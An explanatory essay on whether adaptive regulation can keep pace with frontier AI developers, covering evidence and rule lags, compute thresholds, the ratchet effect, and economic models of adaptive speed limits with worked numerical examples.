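# Can adaptive regulation keep pace with AI developers who respond to each new rule?

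## How adaptive regulation works and where it can fall behind

In adaptive regulation, the regulator plans from the start to revise its rules as evidence arrives, under a procedure set by law. Scholars propose it for technologies that change quickly and whose dangers remain uncertain, because a rule that suits such a technology one year may fit it badly the next. In *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, Bennear and Wiener describe it as a learning process in which the regulator collects and analyses data and adjusts its policy over time.

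In *Adaptive Regulation*, the legal scholar Schrepel (2026) describes adaptive rules as ones whose drafters expect to replace them and focus on how to move from one version to the next. Drafters of "future-proof" rules instead choose words broad enough to cover whatever comes, hoping never to revise them. Schrepel warns that if officials could change rules whenever they liked, firms would not know what the law required of them, and enforcement could become arbitrary. He proposes publishing the conditions and steps for revision in advance, so that firms can foresee how the rules will change even when they cannot foresee the content.

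The most important rules for artificial intelligence (AI) apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies can anticipate revisions to the rules, and they supply much of the evidence behind them. Whether a regulator can keep up depends on how fast it works and on what the companies do while it is learning.

### The regulatory loop

Suppose a regulator fears that large AI models could help people carry out cyberattacks. It announces a rule that any developer using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model must test the model for this ability and file the results.

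Developers then respond, for example by strengthening their safeguards or by changing how they train models, which tests they run, when they release products or how they word their filings. All of these are strategic responses, which are changes a firm makes to its conduct or reports because of a rule or to influence the next one. Gaming is a narrower term for meeting a rule's wording or passing its test while leaving the risk in place.

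After some months, the regulator has filings, incident reports, complaints and perhaps results from its own tests. This evidence reflects an industry that has already reacted to the rule. The regulator uses it to raise or lower its earlier estimate of the danger, then revises the rule, say by lowering the computing threshold or requiring harder tests. Developers respond again, some of them before the revision takes effect if they guessed what was coming.

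The European Union's AI Act already contains parts of such a loop. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) lists the Act's instruments for learning: codes of practice, regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings in which firms try out new systems), controlled access to data, and testing in real-world conditions. Schrepel examined eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024, including the AI Act, against fourteen criteria. He looked for monitoring, signals that trigger a revision, a legal way to make it, and institutions responsible for learning. Most of the laws require data collection and set dates for review, but few name the indicators that should prompt a change. The AI Act does better than most in this respect because its reviews must take account of technological breakthroughs and new risks. However, the European Commission cannot change the Act's definition of an "AI system" without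 new legislation.

### Two delays, and two older problems

A regulator can fall behind at two points. Evidence lag is the time between a change in risk and the regulator's knowledge of it. Rule lag is the time between that knowledge and a binding, enforceable rule. For example, if a model gains a dangerous ability in January, the regulator learns of it in June, and a new rule binds developers from the following June, then the evidence lag is five months and the rule lag is twelve. The two lags need different remedies, since better reporting would shorten the evidence lag but not the rule lag.

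Schrepel's survey found both delays in European law. Evidence can arrive late because only the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, gives regulators data in near real time. Under the other laws, data arrive mostly in annual or multi-year batches, although some laws require firms to report critical incidents within 24 to 72 hours. A regulator may therefore learn of an accident within three days but of a slow, dangerous trend only in the next yearly report. Rules can be slow to change because only the Commission can start a formal revision. National agencies and expert boards may advise it, but their advice has no effect if the Commission lacks the staff or political will to act. Georgetown Law (2025) finds a similar weakness in regulatory tools more generally. Procedures react to events and leave little room for experiment. Their results are sometimes outdated when they appear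 and are hard to revisit, so rule lag can occur both when a rule is made and when it is corrected.

Legal scholars call the broader pattern the pacing problem, meaning that legal institutions, because of how they are built, cannot keep up with technological change. Emborg, in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), traces the argument to the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who made it in 2011, and applies it to the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal assumed that each AI system had a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis or law enforcement, and sorted systems by the risk of that purpose. ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, did not fit this scheme because the same model could draft a poem, write software or discuss a diagnosis. As Schrepel recounts, the European Parliament added a chapter that covers general-purpose models and uses computing thresholds, and it could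 do so only because the Act had not yet passed. Had ChatGPT appeared a year or two later, the original design would already have been law. Emborg also notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Facebook took four and a half years. User numbers are a poor measure of a product's danger, but they show how many people a new risk could reach within a single reporting period.

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Even a regulator that kept pace with technology perfectly would face this dilemma, because in the early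 years there may be nothing yet to learn from. Many risks of generative AI became apparent only once the systems were in wide use, according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026).

Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, adds a political reason why late control is difficult. He argues that American agencies had not regulated fracking, e-cigarettes or autonomous vehicles because the law requires agencies to have a lot of information before they may act, so they put off making rules while the effects are uncertain. Meanwhile the young industry consolidates and gains political influence, and by the time an agency has enough evidence, the industry is strong enough to block it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cited in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), calls the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma",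 because early action may lock in a weak or badly aimed measure, while delay may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Collingridge advised societies to prefer decisions they can correct later, keep several technical options open, and favour systems that still work tolerably when someone has made a mistake. Adaptive regulation applies this advice to law. The regulator acts early, on thin evidence, with a rule that it can easily change. This works only if later evidence is good enough to correct the first guess.

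### Why a responding firm differs from a changing technology

A technology may improve faster than anyone expected, but a rule affects the rate of improvement only if it changes what developers do. Firms can respond to the rule deliberately by reading the draft, taking legal advice and choosing their next step accordingly.

A George Washington University paper, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), names four features of emerging technologies that should shape the rules for them: low information at the start, continual change, the possibility of extreme outcomes, and the possibility that the technology's operators react to regulation, such as by circumvention or backlash. The paper recommends adaptive regulation as the default, chiefly to address low information and continual change. For risks it labels "reactive," it also recommends preparing to cope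 with harms as well as preventing them, so on its account regular updating does not fully solve the problem of operators' reactions.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, helps explain why adaptive regulation can fall behind. It holds that a statistical measure tends to lose its meaning once an authority uses it as a means of control. The computing thresholds in AI rules are a good example. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the value at 10^26 floating point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs in training a model), and the EU's AI Act set one at 10^25. These are proxy thresholds, which use a measurable quantity to decide which models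 a rule covers because risk is so hard to measure directly.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways in which a threshold on training compute can become less effective. Algorithms improve, so each year developers need less computing power to reach the same ability. This would happen even without a threshold, and a regulator could offset it by lowering the threshold on a schedule. But a developer can also obtain comparable abilities below the threshold by building on an existing model or by using distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Lowering the threshold does not stop this, since developers then have reason to stay under the new one. A regulator that counts fewer training runs above the threshold may wrongly conclude that there are fewer dangerous models, when developers have built comparable ones by these other methods.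 The count also doesn't show whether developers were trying to avoid the rule, since smaller models are cheaper to run and a developer might have distilled one anyway.

Computing thresholds can still be useful. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges that they can be poor proxies for risk, but defends them as perhaps the only workable option until governments can evaluate AI systems well. It also distinguishes rules about process, such as a duty to register a large model, from substantive limits on what a developer may deploy. Registration is a small burden and gives the government a better view of the industry. It probably also gives developers less reason to stay below the threshold than a restriction on sales would, so Goodhart's law should have a stronger effect as the consequences of crossing the threshold grow.

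The Lucas critique, made by the American economist Robert Lucas in 1976, is that one cannot safely forecast the effect of a new policy from behaviour observed under an old one, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives a theoretical example in AI. Its model includes a developer of a general-purpose system and a specialist who adapts that system for a particular field, both of whom can invest in safety. Without a rule, the specialist always adds a certain amount of safety to the developer's level. The model then adds a regulator who sets a minimum.

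Suppose a finished product would reach a safety level of 10 without any rule. In the model, setting a minimum of 9 can lower its safety to 9, even though past data would suggest that the rule will change nothing because the product already exceeds it. This happens when the general-purpose developer does better under an arrangement where the product just meets the minimum than it did without regulation. A plausible explanation is that the developer invests less because the specialist must now make up any shortfall. A minimum of 10 or more cannot backfire in this way. The result is a theorem about two stylised firms, so it doesn't show how often real firms behave like this. It does show how a regulator with accurate data on safety investment can still get the forecast wrong, because the data came from a world without the rule.

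### How far the estimate trails: a worked example

A small calculation separates the harm done by delay from the harm done by misreporting. Suppose the true danger rises by g each month on the regulator's scale, and firms report it monthly but understate it by a constant b. After each report, the regulator moves its estimate toward the reported figure by a fraction k of the gap between them. This fraction ranges from close to 0, where the estimate hardly moves, to 1, where the regulator fully accepts the latest report.

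Call the amount by which the estimate trails the truth L. During the month the danger rises by g, so the old estimate is now L + g below the truth. The report is b below the truth. The report therefore stands above the old estimate by

L + g − b

and the regulator raises its estimate by k times this amount. If this goes on for long enough, L settles at a constant value, the steady state. For L to stay constant, the estimate must rise each month by exactly as much as the danger does:

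k(L + g − b) = g

Dividing by k and rearranging gives

L = g/k − g + b = g(1 − k)/k + b

If the danger rises by one unit a month (g = 1) and firms report honestly (b = 0), the estimate trails the truth by 3 units when k = 0.25 and by 1 unit when k = 0.5. These are evidence lags of three months and one month. If firms understate the danger by 2 units, the estimate trails by 5 units when k = 0.25 and by 3 when k = 0.5.

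Setting k = 1 would remove the delay, but it would also expose the estimate to all the noise in each month's report. A report may be too high because a test went wrong, or too low because nobody looked in the right place. Suppose these random errors are independent from month to month and have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 3. A lower k reduces their effect by averaging over more past reports. If V is the variance of the resulting random error in the estimate, then in the steady state V = (1 − k)²V + 9k², which gives V = 9k/(2 − k). The last column of the table shows the square root of V, which is the standard deviation of the estimate's random error.

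| k | Trails by, honest reports | Trails by, b = 2 | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 5 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3.0 |

With honest reports, the average squared error for these numbers is smallest at k = 0.5, where it is 4, compared with about 10 at k = 0.25 and 9 at k = 1. If a regulator believes every report completely (k = 1), its estimate has no delay but jumps about, and if its rules follow that estimate, developers will have to comply with changes caused only by chance. The best k is higher when danger rises quickly and lower when reports are noisy.

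Faster updating (a higher k) does not reduce b, the amount by which firms' reports understate the true value. It only brings the estimate closer to what firms report, so if the reports are 2 too low, the estimate will end up at least 2 too low on average. Worse, the regulator cannot detect the understatement by studying the reports. In the steady state, each new report exceeds the old estimate by g/k, which is 2 a month when k = 0.5, whether or not firms are honest. The regulator can tell from that persistent gap that it is running late, and can correct for the delay by projecting the trend forward. To find b, however, it needs a source that the firms do not control, such as its own tests or an audit.

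The understatement may also grow. If strong results lead to a stricter rule, firms have a reason to hide more of what their models can do. Economists call this the ratchet effect. If firms understate the danger by an extra 0.5 each month, the reported danger rises half as fast as the real danger. The gap that the regulator watches then shrinks, and the true error grows by 0.5 a month without limit.

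Rule lag adds to the gap. If the regulator needs another twelve months to turn its estimate into a binding rule, and does not allow for the danger's growth in that time, the rule in force trails by a further 12 units. With honest reports, the total gap is 15 units for k = 0.25 and 13 for k = 0.5. Doubling the speed of updating therefore removes 2 units, less than the 3 the regulator would gain by shortening its procedure by three months.

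The example assumes that g and b stay the same whatever the regulator does, which leaves it open to the Lucas critique. A strict rule might slow the growth of danger, but it might give firms more to conceal. Real dangers also do not rise in a straight line, so the projection that corrects for delay in the example could fail when an ability appears suddenly.

### Five positions

According to Emborg, a government can close a gap in pace by speeding up oversight, slowing the technology down, or both. The five main positions in the debate over AI developers also differ on how much developers' strategic responses matter.

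Supporters of an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far developers may scale up in each period, argue that a regulator can keep up by revising the cap as evidence arrives. Sceptics expect developers to stay ahead because developers know more than the regulator and can adjust both their conduct and their reports to each rule. Advocates of slower, announced updates want the regulator to commit to a published timetable, so that firms can plan and have less to gain from trying to influence the next revision. Others would fix limits before the evidence is in, arguing that proof of a catastrophic danger may arrive too late to act on. Some would instead give the regulator the staff, access and legal powers to learn sooner and make binding rules faster.

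## The case that a learning regulator can keep up: caps that move with the evidence

Supporters of an adaptive speed limit accept that developers know more than the regulator and will respond to each rule. They argue that the regulator can still do well without finding out what developers know. It only has to cap the scale of the technology at the level it would choose on its own evidence, and raise the cap when that evidence improves. The argument rests on economic models of a technology whose harms are still unknown. These models differ mainly in where the evidence about harm comes from, and therefore in the policies they support.

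### Waiting, testing and adopting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. In their model, everyone sees the same evidence, and society learns about the danger by waiting, whatever regulators and firms do. Adopting early exposes society to the danger without teaching it anything, and an economy that waits can still adopt later if the news is good. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) summarises the result as an incentive to delay adoption.

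Guerreiro and colleagues themselves study a regulator who can order a test. Their model has one developer and two periods. In the first period the developer can release its product to a limited group of users, and a larger group is more likely to yield useful evidence about harm. Without regulation, the developer picks too large a group, because it ignores the harm to everyone else and is more optimistic than society. Under the best policy, the regulator allows full release at once if the uncertainty is small. If it is large, the regulator limits the number of test users, looks at the results, and then either approves full release or orders the product off the market. In the model, this policy achieves the best possible outcome for society, even though the regulator never learns what the developer believes. It works because the test results are public and withdrawal ends the harm.

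Joshua Gans's *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) builds on Acemoglu and Lensman but assumes that people learn about AI's social costs only by adopting it, which economists call learning by doing. Early use therefore produces evidence for later decisions, which can justify adopting AI faster. This conclusion holds only if society can still reverse the adoption after finding out that the technology is harmful.

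Frontier AI probably involves both kinds of learning. Researchers may find a flaw in a model months after its release, and some abilities may appear only when someone trains a larger model. A regulator would then have reasons both to wait and to go ahead, and the balance would depend on how much of the scaling it could undo. The economic models of Acemoglu and Lensman and of Gans also assume that the developer has no better evidence than the regulator, which seems unlikely when the developer trains and tests its own models.

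### A quota that follows the regulator's belief

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, assume instead that the developer learns privately. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and neither side knows which at the start. The developer decides how far to take it. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat every step as irreversible because people who have learnt to build a bomb cannot unlearn it. The developer will also accept more risk than society would, perhaps because it bears only part of the harm, collects an outsized share of the gains, or is racing against rivals.

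The regulator in this model does not know what the developer will learn privately, how soon, or whether there is anything to learn, and it cannot sensibly assign a probability to every possibility. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the policy with the best worst-case guarantee, the one that leaves society best off under whichever kind of private learning is worst for that policy.

The answer is a quota on how far the developer takes the technology, with no charge up to the quota and a prohibitive penalty beyond it. The 2024 version of the paper adds a flat fee for taking part. In their November 2025 revision, Koh and Sanguanmoo drop the fee and judge policies only by the technology's benefits and harms.

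The quota does not discourage a developer from stopping before the limit, as it will often want to do if it privately discovers a danger. Because the developer tolerates more risk than society does, any finding bad enough to make it stop would also have persuaded society to stop. The hard limit matters when the developer wants to continue and the regulator cannot tell whether the developer's confidence is justified.

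If the regulator also learns, it can adjust the quota as development proceeds. At each stage, it weighs the risk of allowing further development against the expected benefits and the value of what it would learn. It raises the quota as it grows more optimistic and lowers it as it grows more worried. A lowered quota may stop the developer earlier than either side first expected.

Only the regulator's own evidence moves the quota, so the developer gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence or hiding good results, and the ratchet effect does not arise. In the 2025 version of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo find that asking the developer to report what it knows cannot improve the payoff that the quota can guarantee. They also allow for a regulator who sees the same evidence as the developer after a delay. A longer delay lowers the guaranteed payoff, but no other policy could guarantee more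 with the same late evidence.

### From a quota to a speed limit

The quota depends mainly on how far the technology has gone. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, also account for time, so that people learn both by scaling the technology up and by waiting. These two sources of evidence can depend on each other. For example, a side effect may show only after a product has been in wide use for long enough, and a new finding may change how an old test result should be read. Their theorems allow for such cases because they put almost no restriction on how the evidence arrives.

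In each period the developer chooses a scale at least as large as the one before. It knows everything the regulator knows and possibly more. If society's payoff is v, the developer's is u = g(v), where g is an increasing convex function, meaning that its slope never falls as v rises. Developer and society therefore agree on which outcomes are better, but the developer gives losses less weight relative to gains than society does.

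An adaptive speed limit is a sequence of caps on the developer's scale, one for each period. The regulator may base each cap on everything it knows at that scale and date, but on nothing it learns later. In this model, the regulator never lowers the cap, because a lower cap could not undo what has already happened. If it is worried, it stops raising the cap. The developer pays nothing for staying at or below the cap and is forbidden to exceed it. The policy is called a speed limit because the developer can grow in one period by at most the difference between its present scale and the next cap.

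The regulator works out which growth path would be best for society if it ran the technology itself with only its own evidence, and uses that path as the schedule of caps. The path takes account of what the regulator would learn from each step and of the fact that no step can be reversed.

### A two-period example

Suppose the scale can be 0, 1 or 2 and can never be reduced. The chance that the technology is safe is 0.8. If it is safe, society and the developer each gain 1 per unit of scale in each period. If it is not, society loses 4 and the developer loses 1 per unit of scale in each period. Payoffs in the two periods count equally.

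If the technology is safe with probability p, each unit of scale is worth p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 per period to society and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to the developer.

Running the technology at scale 1 or more in period 1 produces public evidence before period 2. With probability 0.75 the evidence is favorable and the chance of safety rises from 0.8 to 0.9; otherwise it falls to 0.5. The average chance of safety remains 0.8, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8.

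| Chance that the technology is safe | Value of one unit to society | Value of one unit to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (period 1) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 (after good news) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 (after bad news) | −1.5 | 0 |

With no cap, the developer goes straight to scale 2, because this earns it 2 × 0.6 in each period, or 2.4 in all. Starting at 1 and expanding only after good news would earn it 0.6 + 0.75 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.8. Society gets nothing in period 1, since a unit is worth 0 at that point. In period 2 the scale is 2 whatever the news, so society's expected payoff is

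0 + 0.75 × 2 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 × (−1.5) = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0

Now suppose the regulator sets a cap of 1 and raises it to 2 only if the news is good. The developer runs at 1 in period 1. After good news it expands to 2, and after bad news it remains at 1, since scale cannot fall. Society gets

0 + 0.75 × 2 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 × (−1.5) = 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375

If the regulator sets the same cap but revises it too late to affect period 2, the scale stays at 1 throughout. Society gets

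0 + 0.75 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 × (−1.5) = 0.375 − 0.375 = 0

The late cap is no better than no cap. The cap's whole value came from the revision, because the good and bad cases cancel out at a constant scale. If period 2 lasts a year and the revision arrives m months into it, society's benefit is 0.375 × (1 − m/12), so a six-month lag halves it.

The harm from a delay also depends on what happens by default. Here the cap stays at 1 until the regulator acts, so if the regulator is late, society misses some of the gains from a safe technology. Under the opposite default, the cap would rise to 2 automatically unless the regulator objected in time. If the regulator objected too late after bad news, the scale would stay at 2, assuming the developer expands when it is indifferent. The average is again 0, but society's expected loss after bad news is now 3, twice as much as before.

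Small changes to the example reproduce the earlier results. If news arrived with time alone, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best cap for period 1 would be 0. Society would expand to scale 2 after good news and stay at 0 after bad news, for an expected payoff of 0.75 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75. If news came only from use but the regulator could order a complete withdrawal, as in the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, society would also get 0.75. It could allow scale 2 at the start without losing anything, which is the kind of case Gans has in mind. Society's expected payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.375 when it has to learn from a scale that nobody can reverse.

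### Why no policy can guarantee more

*Technology Speed Limits* proves in Theorem 1 that this kind of cap has the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the developer privately learns and however risk-loving it is within the model's limits.

One part shows that no policy can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve by running the technology itself. The developer might know nothing beyond what the regulator knows, and then any path it chose, under any tax or rule, would be one the regulator could have picked from the same evidence. In the example, the best such path gives 0.375.

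The other part shows that the speed limit never does worse than this. If the developer always runs at the cap, it follows the regulator's chosen path exactly. If it stays below the cap, it does so because it prefers to, perhaps on private evidence. Society must be at least as well off as it would have been at the cap, and the example makes it easy to see why. One unit less for one period is worth 4 − 5p to society and 1 − 2p to the developer. The difference is

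(4 − 5p) − (1 − 2p) = 3(1 − p)

which is never negative. Whenever the developer gains by holding back, society gains at least as much.

The general proof is harder because a developer may also hold back to keep its options open. It might expect a small profit from expanding today but fear bad news next year, when it could no longer shrink. Koh and Sanguanmoo work backwards from the final period to show that society's gain from the smaller scale is at least the developer's gain divided by the slope of g just above zero. That slope is 1 in the example.

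Private knowledge can therefore only raise society's payoff under the cap. Suppose the developer knows from the outset whether the technology is safe. If it is harmful, the developer never launches it. If it is safe, the developer runs at 1 in period 1 and at whatever the cap allows afterwards. The technology is safe and the public news good with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, and it is safe and the news bad with probability 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Society's expected payoff is

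0.8 × 1 + 0.675 × 2 + 0.125 × 1 = 2.275

In the same case, the cap can also leave society worse off. Without it, the fully informed developer would run a safe technology at scale 2 in both periods, and society would get 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The cap is therefore the better policy when the developer knows little, but not when it knows a great deal. A regulator that trusted a developer's judgement would have good reason not to cap it. The argument for the cap is that the regulator cannot tell which kind of developer it faces, and trusting the wrong one may be an irreversible mistake.

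### Why a tax can fail badly

Many economists would rather tax harm than ration the activity that causes it. A Pigouvian tax charges a firm for the damage it does to others and lets it decide how much to produce. In the example, a charge of 0.6 per unit and period reduces the developer's payoff from 2p − 1 to 2p − 1.6, which is exactly 0.4 times society's payoff of 5p − 4. The developer would then use its private knowledge to make the same choices society would.

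But to set that charge, the regulator has to know how much the developer stands to lose. Suppose the developer loses only 0.5 per unit from a harmful technology, perhaps because it expects bankruptcy to shield it from the rest. After the same tax of 0.6, it earns 0.4 by going straight to scale 2 and 0.3875 by starting at 1 and expanding only after good news, so it goes straight to 2 and society gets 0. Under the adaptive cap, society still gets 0.375.

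Developers' beliefs about risk raise a similar difficulty. Guerreiro and colleagues compare taxes on damage that has already occurred with taxes on expected damage. An optimistic developer expects to owe little for actual damage, so it takes too many risks. Limited liability makes this worse, since a developer cannot pay more than it has. A tax on expected damage can correct for optimism, but only if the regulator knows how optimistic the developer is. Because the correction makes optimists pay more, developers would pretend to be pessimistic about their own products. The regulator does not need to know a developer's beliefs to limit the number of test users and then decide whether to approve the product.

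Koh and Sanguanmoo describe another problem, which they call weak optimism. Some dangers give no sign until a disaster happens, and each uneventful month makes a developer a little more confident. Its confidence may grow just enough to justify going further at the price it faces, even though society would have stopped on the same evidence.

The example shows this if the tax is slightly too low, at 0.5 instead of 0.6. For a developer with the original payoffs and no private evidence, going straight to scale 2 earns 2.4 and costs 2 in tax, leaving 0.4. The cautious plan earns 1.8 and costs 1.375 in tax, because the developer expects to run 1 + 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.75 units. This leaves 0.425, so the developer chooses caution and society gets its 0.375.

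Now suppose the developer runs a private safety test before launching anything. One time in 81, the test proves that the technology is harmful and the developer abandons it. Otherwise the test finds nothing, and the chance that the technology is safe rises from 0.8 to 0.81. Going straight to 2 is now worth 0.480 after tax and the cautious plan 0.475, so the developer goes straight to 2, and society's expected payoff falls to 80/81 × 4 × 0.05, or about 0.20. Under the adaptive cap, the same test would have raised society's payoff to 0.49, because the developer would still have had to start at 1 and would have abandoned the rare technology that failed the test. As Koh and Sanguanmoo put it, "a little learning is dangerous" when regulation is not strict enough.

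The damage in this small example is limited because the scale stops at 2. In one case in the 2024 paper, where the developer is unregulated, the damage has no limit. Suppose a harmful technology at scale l causes a loss of e^l to the developer and e^(3l) to society, where e is about 2.72. As the scale grows, the developer needs more confidence to continue, so the chance that it is still going with a harmful technology falls by a factor of e², about 7.4, for each extra unit of scale. But society's loss at that scale rises by a factor of e³, about 20. Each extra unit therefore multiplies the expected loss by e, and the loss grows without limit as the possible scale increases. The same happens whenever society's exponent is more than twice the developer's.

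A tax that rises steeply enough with scale can prevent this if the regulator knows the developer's preferences. The 2024 paper treats a hard quota as the limiting case of such a tax. If the regulator doesn't know the preferences, no finite tax is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in the 2025 version that any policy without a hard limit can do arbitrarily badly as the possible scale grows, provided potential harm eventually outgrows potential benefit by any margin. Someone who thinks the worst harm from AI is bounded, or that benefits grow as fast as harms, has less reason to prefer a cap to a tax.

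### Why the regulator needs no promise

A policy can look good when a regulator announces it and still fail if the regulator later wants to abandon it. Developers who foresee this will act on what they expect the regulator to do. Economists call a policy time-consistent if the regulator still wants to follow it at every later date, so it needs no credible promise to stick to it. *Technology Speed Limits* proves (Theorem 2) that the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best worst-case guarantee, assuming that the technology can take only a finite number of scales, as in the example.

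The regulator has reason to keep to the cap both when a developer stops early and when one asks for more room. If a developer stops below the cap in the hope of a subsidy to continue, the regulator has no reason to offer one. The developer faces no charge below the cap, so stopping there is a sign that it has found something worrying. If a developer reaches the cap and asks for more room, the regulator cannot tell whether its confidence is well founded or just weak optimism, so the worry that justified the cap still applies. The regulator moves the cap only when its own evidence changes, as the original policy provided.

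The harder part of the theorem is that no other policy with the same guarantee passes this test. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that every such policy must have the same hard limit and must not penalise the developer for reaching it, since a penalty might discourage the developer from expanding a safe technology. The regulator could keep the guarantee while rewarding the developer for reaching the limit, but the reward introduces the temptation to change course.

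Suppose in the example the regulator promises a bonus of 0.3 for adding the second unit after good public news. The public estimate of the chance of safety is 0.9, but the developer has private evidence that puts it at 0.4. Without the bonus, the developer would earn 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2 from the second unit, so it would stay at scale 1. With the bonus it earns 0.1, so it expands. The expected value of that unit to society is 5 × 0.4 − 4 = −2. A regulator that anticipates this would want to cancel the bonus before the developer decides, because a developer with bad news stops sooner without it. Koh and Sanguanmoo work backwards, applying the same reasoning at every date and scale, and remove each reward until only the plain cap is left.

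This result partly addresses the worry about strategic responses. A developer cannot gain by stalling or by pressing against the limit, since neither would change what the regulator wants to do next. But the result does not settle the broader choice between commitment and discretion, because it assumes that the regulator's goals always match society's and that the regulator never gives in to pressure.

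### Caps in medicine and finance

Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their quota to existing practice. American drug regulation lets a company test a new medicine on progressively larger groups of people, and stops the trials if interim results are poor. In finance, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority proposed a regulatory sandbox in 2015, with a six-month limit on trials. The UK and Switzerland also limited the number of customers or the volume of deposits. By 2020, more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted some form of regulatory sandbox.

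Sandboxes have a mixed record in finance. One study found that the UK sandbox helped new financial firms raise 15% more capital. But a ten-year legal retrospective by Allen, cited by Koh and Sanguanmoo, describes financial regulators who became promoters of the firms they had admitted. It links this to the spread of harmful products such as predatory loans. Koh and Sanguanmoo read this as a sandbox with a hidden subsidy. If a regulator wants its chosen firms to succeed and helps them, the firms have less reason to stop when they discover a problem. Their theory implies that regulators should keep the limit but stop favouring the firms they admit.

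These precedents show that regulators can run staged limits for decades, but they are weaker evidence about frontier AI. A drug trial has a countable number of participants, and a regulator can take a drug or a loan product off the market. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, cannot recall the copies.

Slow growth also gives researchers time to find safeguards and legislators time to write laws, a benefit the basic model leaves out. Koh and Sanguanmoo account for it by letting a harmful technology become safe at some rate, which is lower when the technology is already large. This changes the best caps, but an adaptive speed limit still has the best guarantee and is still the only time-consistent policy that does. They do not claim that a binding cap is needed now. Writing in June 2026, they judged the 2023 open letter calling for a pause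 in giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because continued scaling had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. A regulator could set the cap well above the present scale and let it bind only if the evidence worsened.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume that scale is a single number the regulator can measure. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that for AI it might be the number of operations used in training. Sceptics who expect developers to stay ahead cite Goodhart's law in reply. If distillation or a similar method lets the danger grow while the measured scale stays the same, a cap on scale no longer limits the danger, and the theorems' guarantee fails.

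The cap must also be enforceable. The formal definition makes the penalty infinite, but it only needs to be large enough that no developer would choose to pay it. The sceptics also doubt that a cap can be enforced, especially on scaling that takes place inside a company before any product appears. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor and enforce them.

Finally, the theorems assume that the regulator can revise the cap as soon as it learns something. They allow a long evidence lag but no rule lag. Critics of nearly every kind deny that present law comes close to allowing this. Those who want a faster regulator treat immediate revision as a goal for institutional reform. Supporters of slower, announced updates doubt that a regulator should have so much discretion. Those who would fix limits in advance, such as a ceiling on the hazard (the chance per month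 of a catastrophe), doubt that even immediate revision would come soon enough.

These models also assume that the regulator's evidence depends only on the scale of the technology and the date. A developer can limit what the regulator learns by growing more slowly, but at any given scale it cannot hide a test result or delay an incident report. This assumption matters when a regulator relies on developers for its data, because a developer that could do these things might turn bad public news into good. In the two-period example, if a developer always managed to make the news look good, the regulator would raise its cap to 2 every time, and society's expected payoff would fall from 0.375 to 0. The case for speed limits therefore depends as much on whether regulators can obtain evidence that developers do not control as on how quickly they revise the caps.

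## The case that developers will stay ahead

Sceptics doubt that a regulator can rely on the evidence it uses to revise its rules, because developers supply much of that evidence and know how the regulator will use it. If a good safety result this year leads to a stricter requirement next year, developers have a reason not to produce good results. Fixed rules would not give them this reason, so sceptics conclude that revising rules in response to evidence makes the evidence less reliable.

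### The ratchet effect

Economists first studied this problem in centrally planned economies, where a planner set each factory a target and raised it if the factory did well. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) says managers and economists had long known that factories held back output to avoid harder targets later. Capitalist firms have the same problem. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* gives the example of sales staff whose bonus depends on beating a quota that their employer adjusts to past sales.

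In his 1980 examples of the ratchet effect, Martin Weitzman assumed that the planner would stick to a given formula for revising targets. Freixas and colleagues dropped that assumption. In their model, a firm has high or low productivity, only the firm knows which, and the planner chooses a new payment scheme after seeing the first year's output. The planner can sometimes get a productive firm to reveal itself, but it usually has to pay more for each unit of output in the first year than it would if there were no second year.

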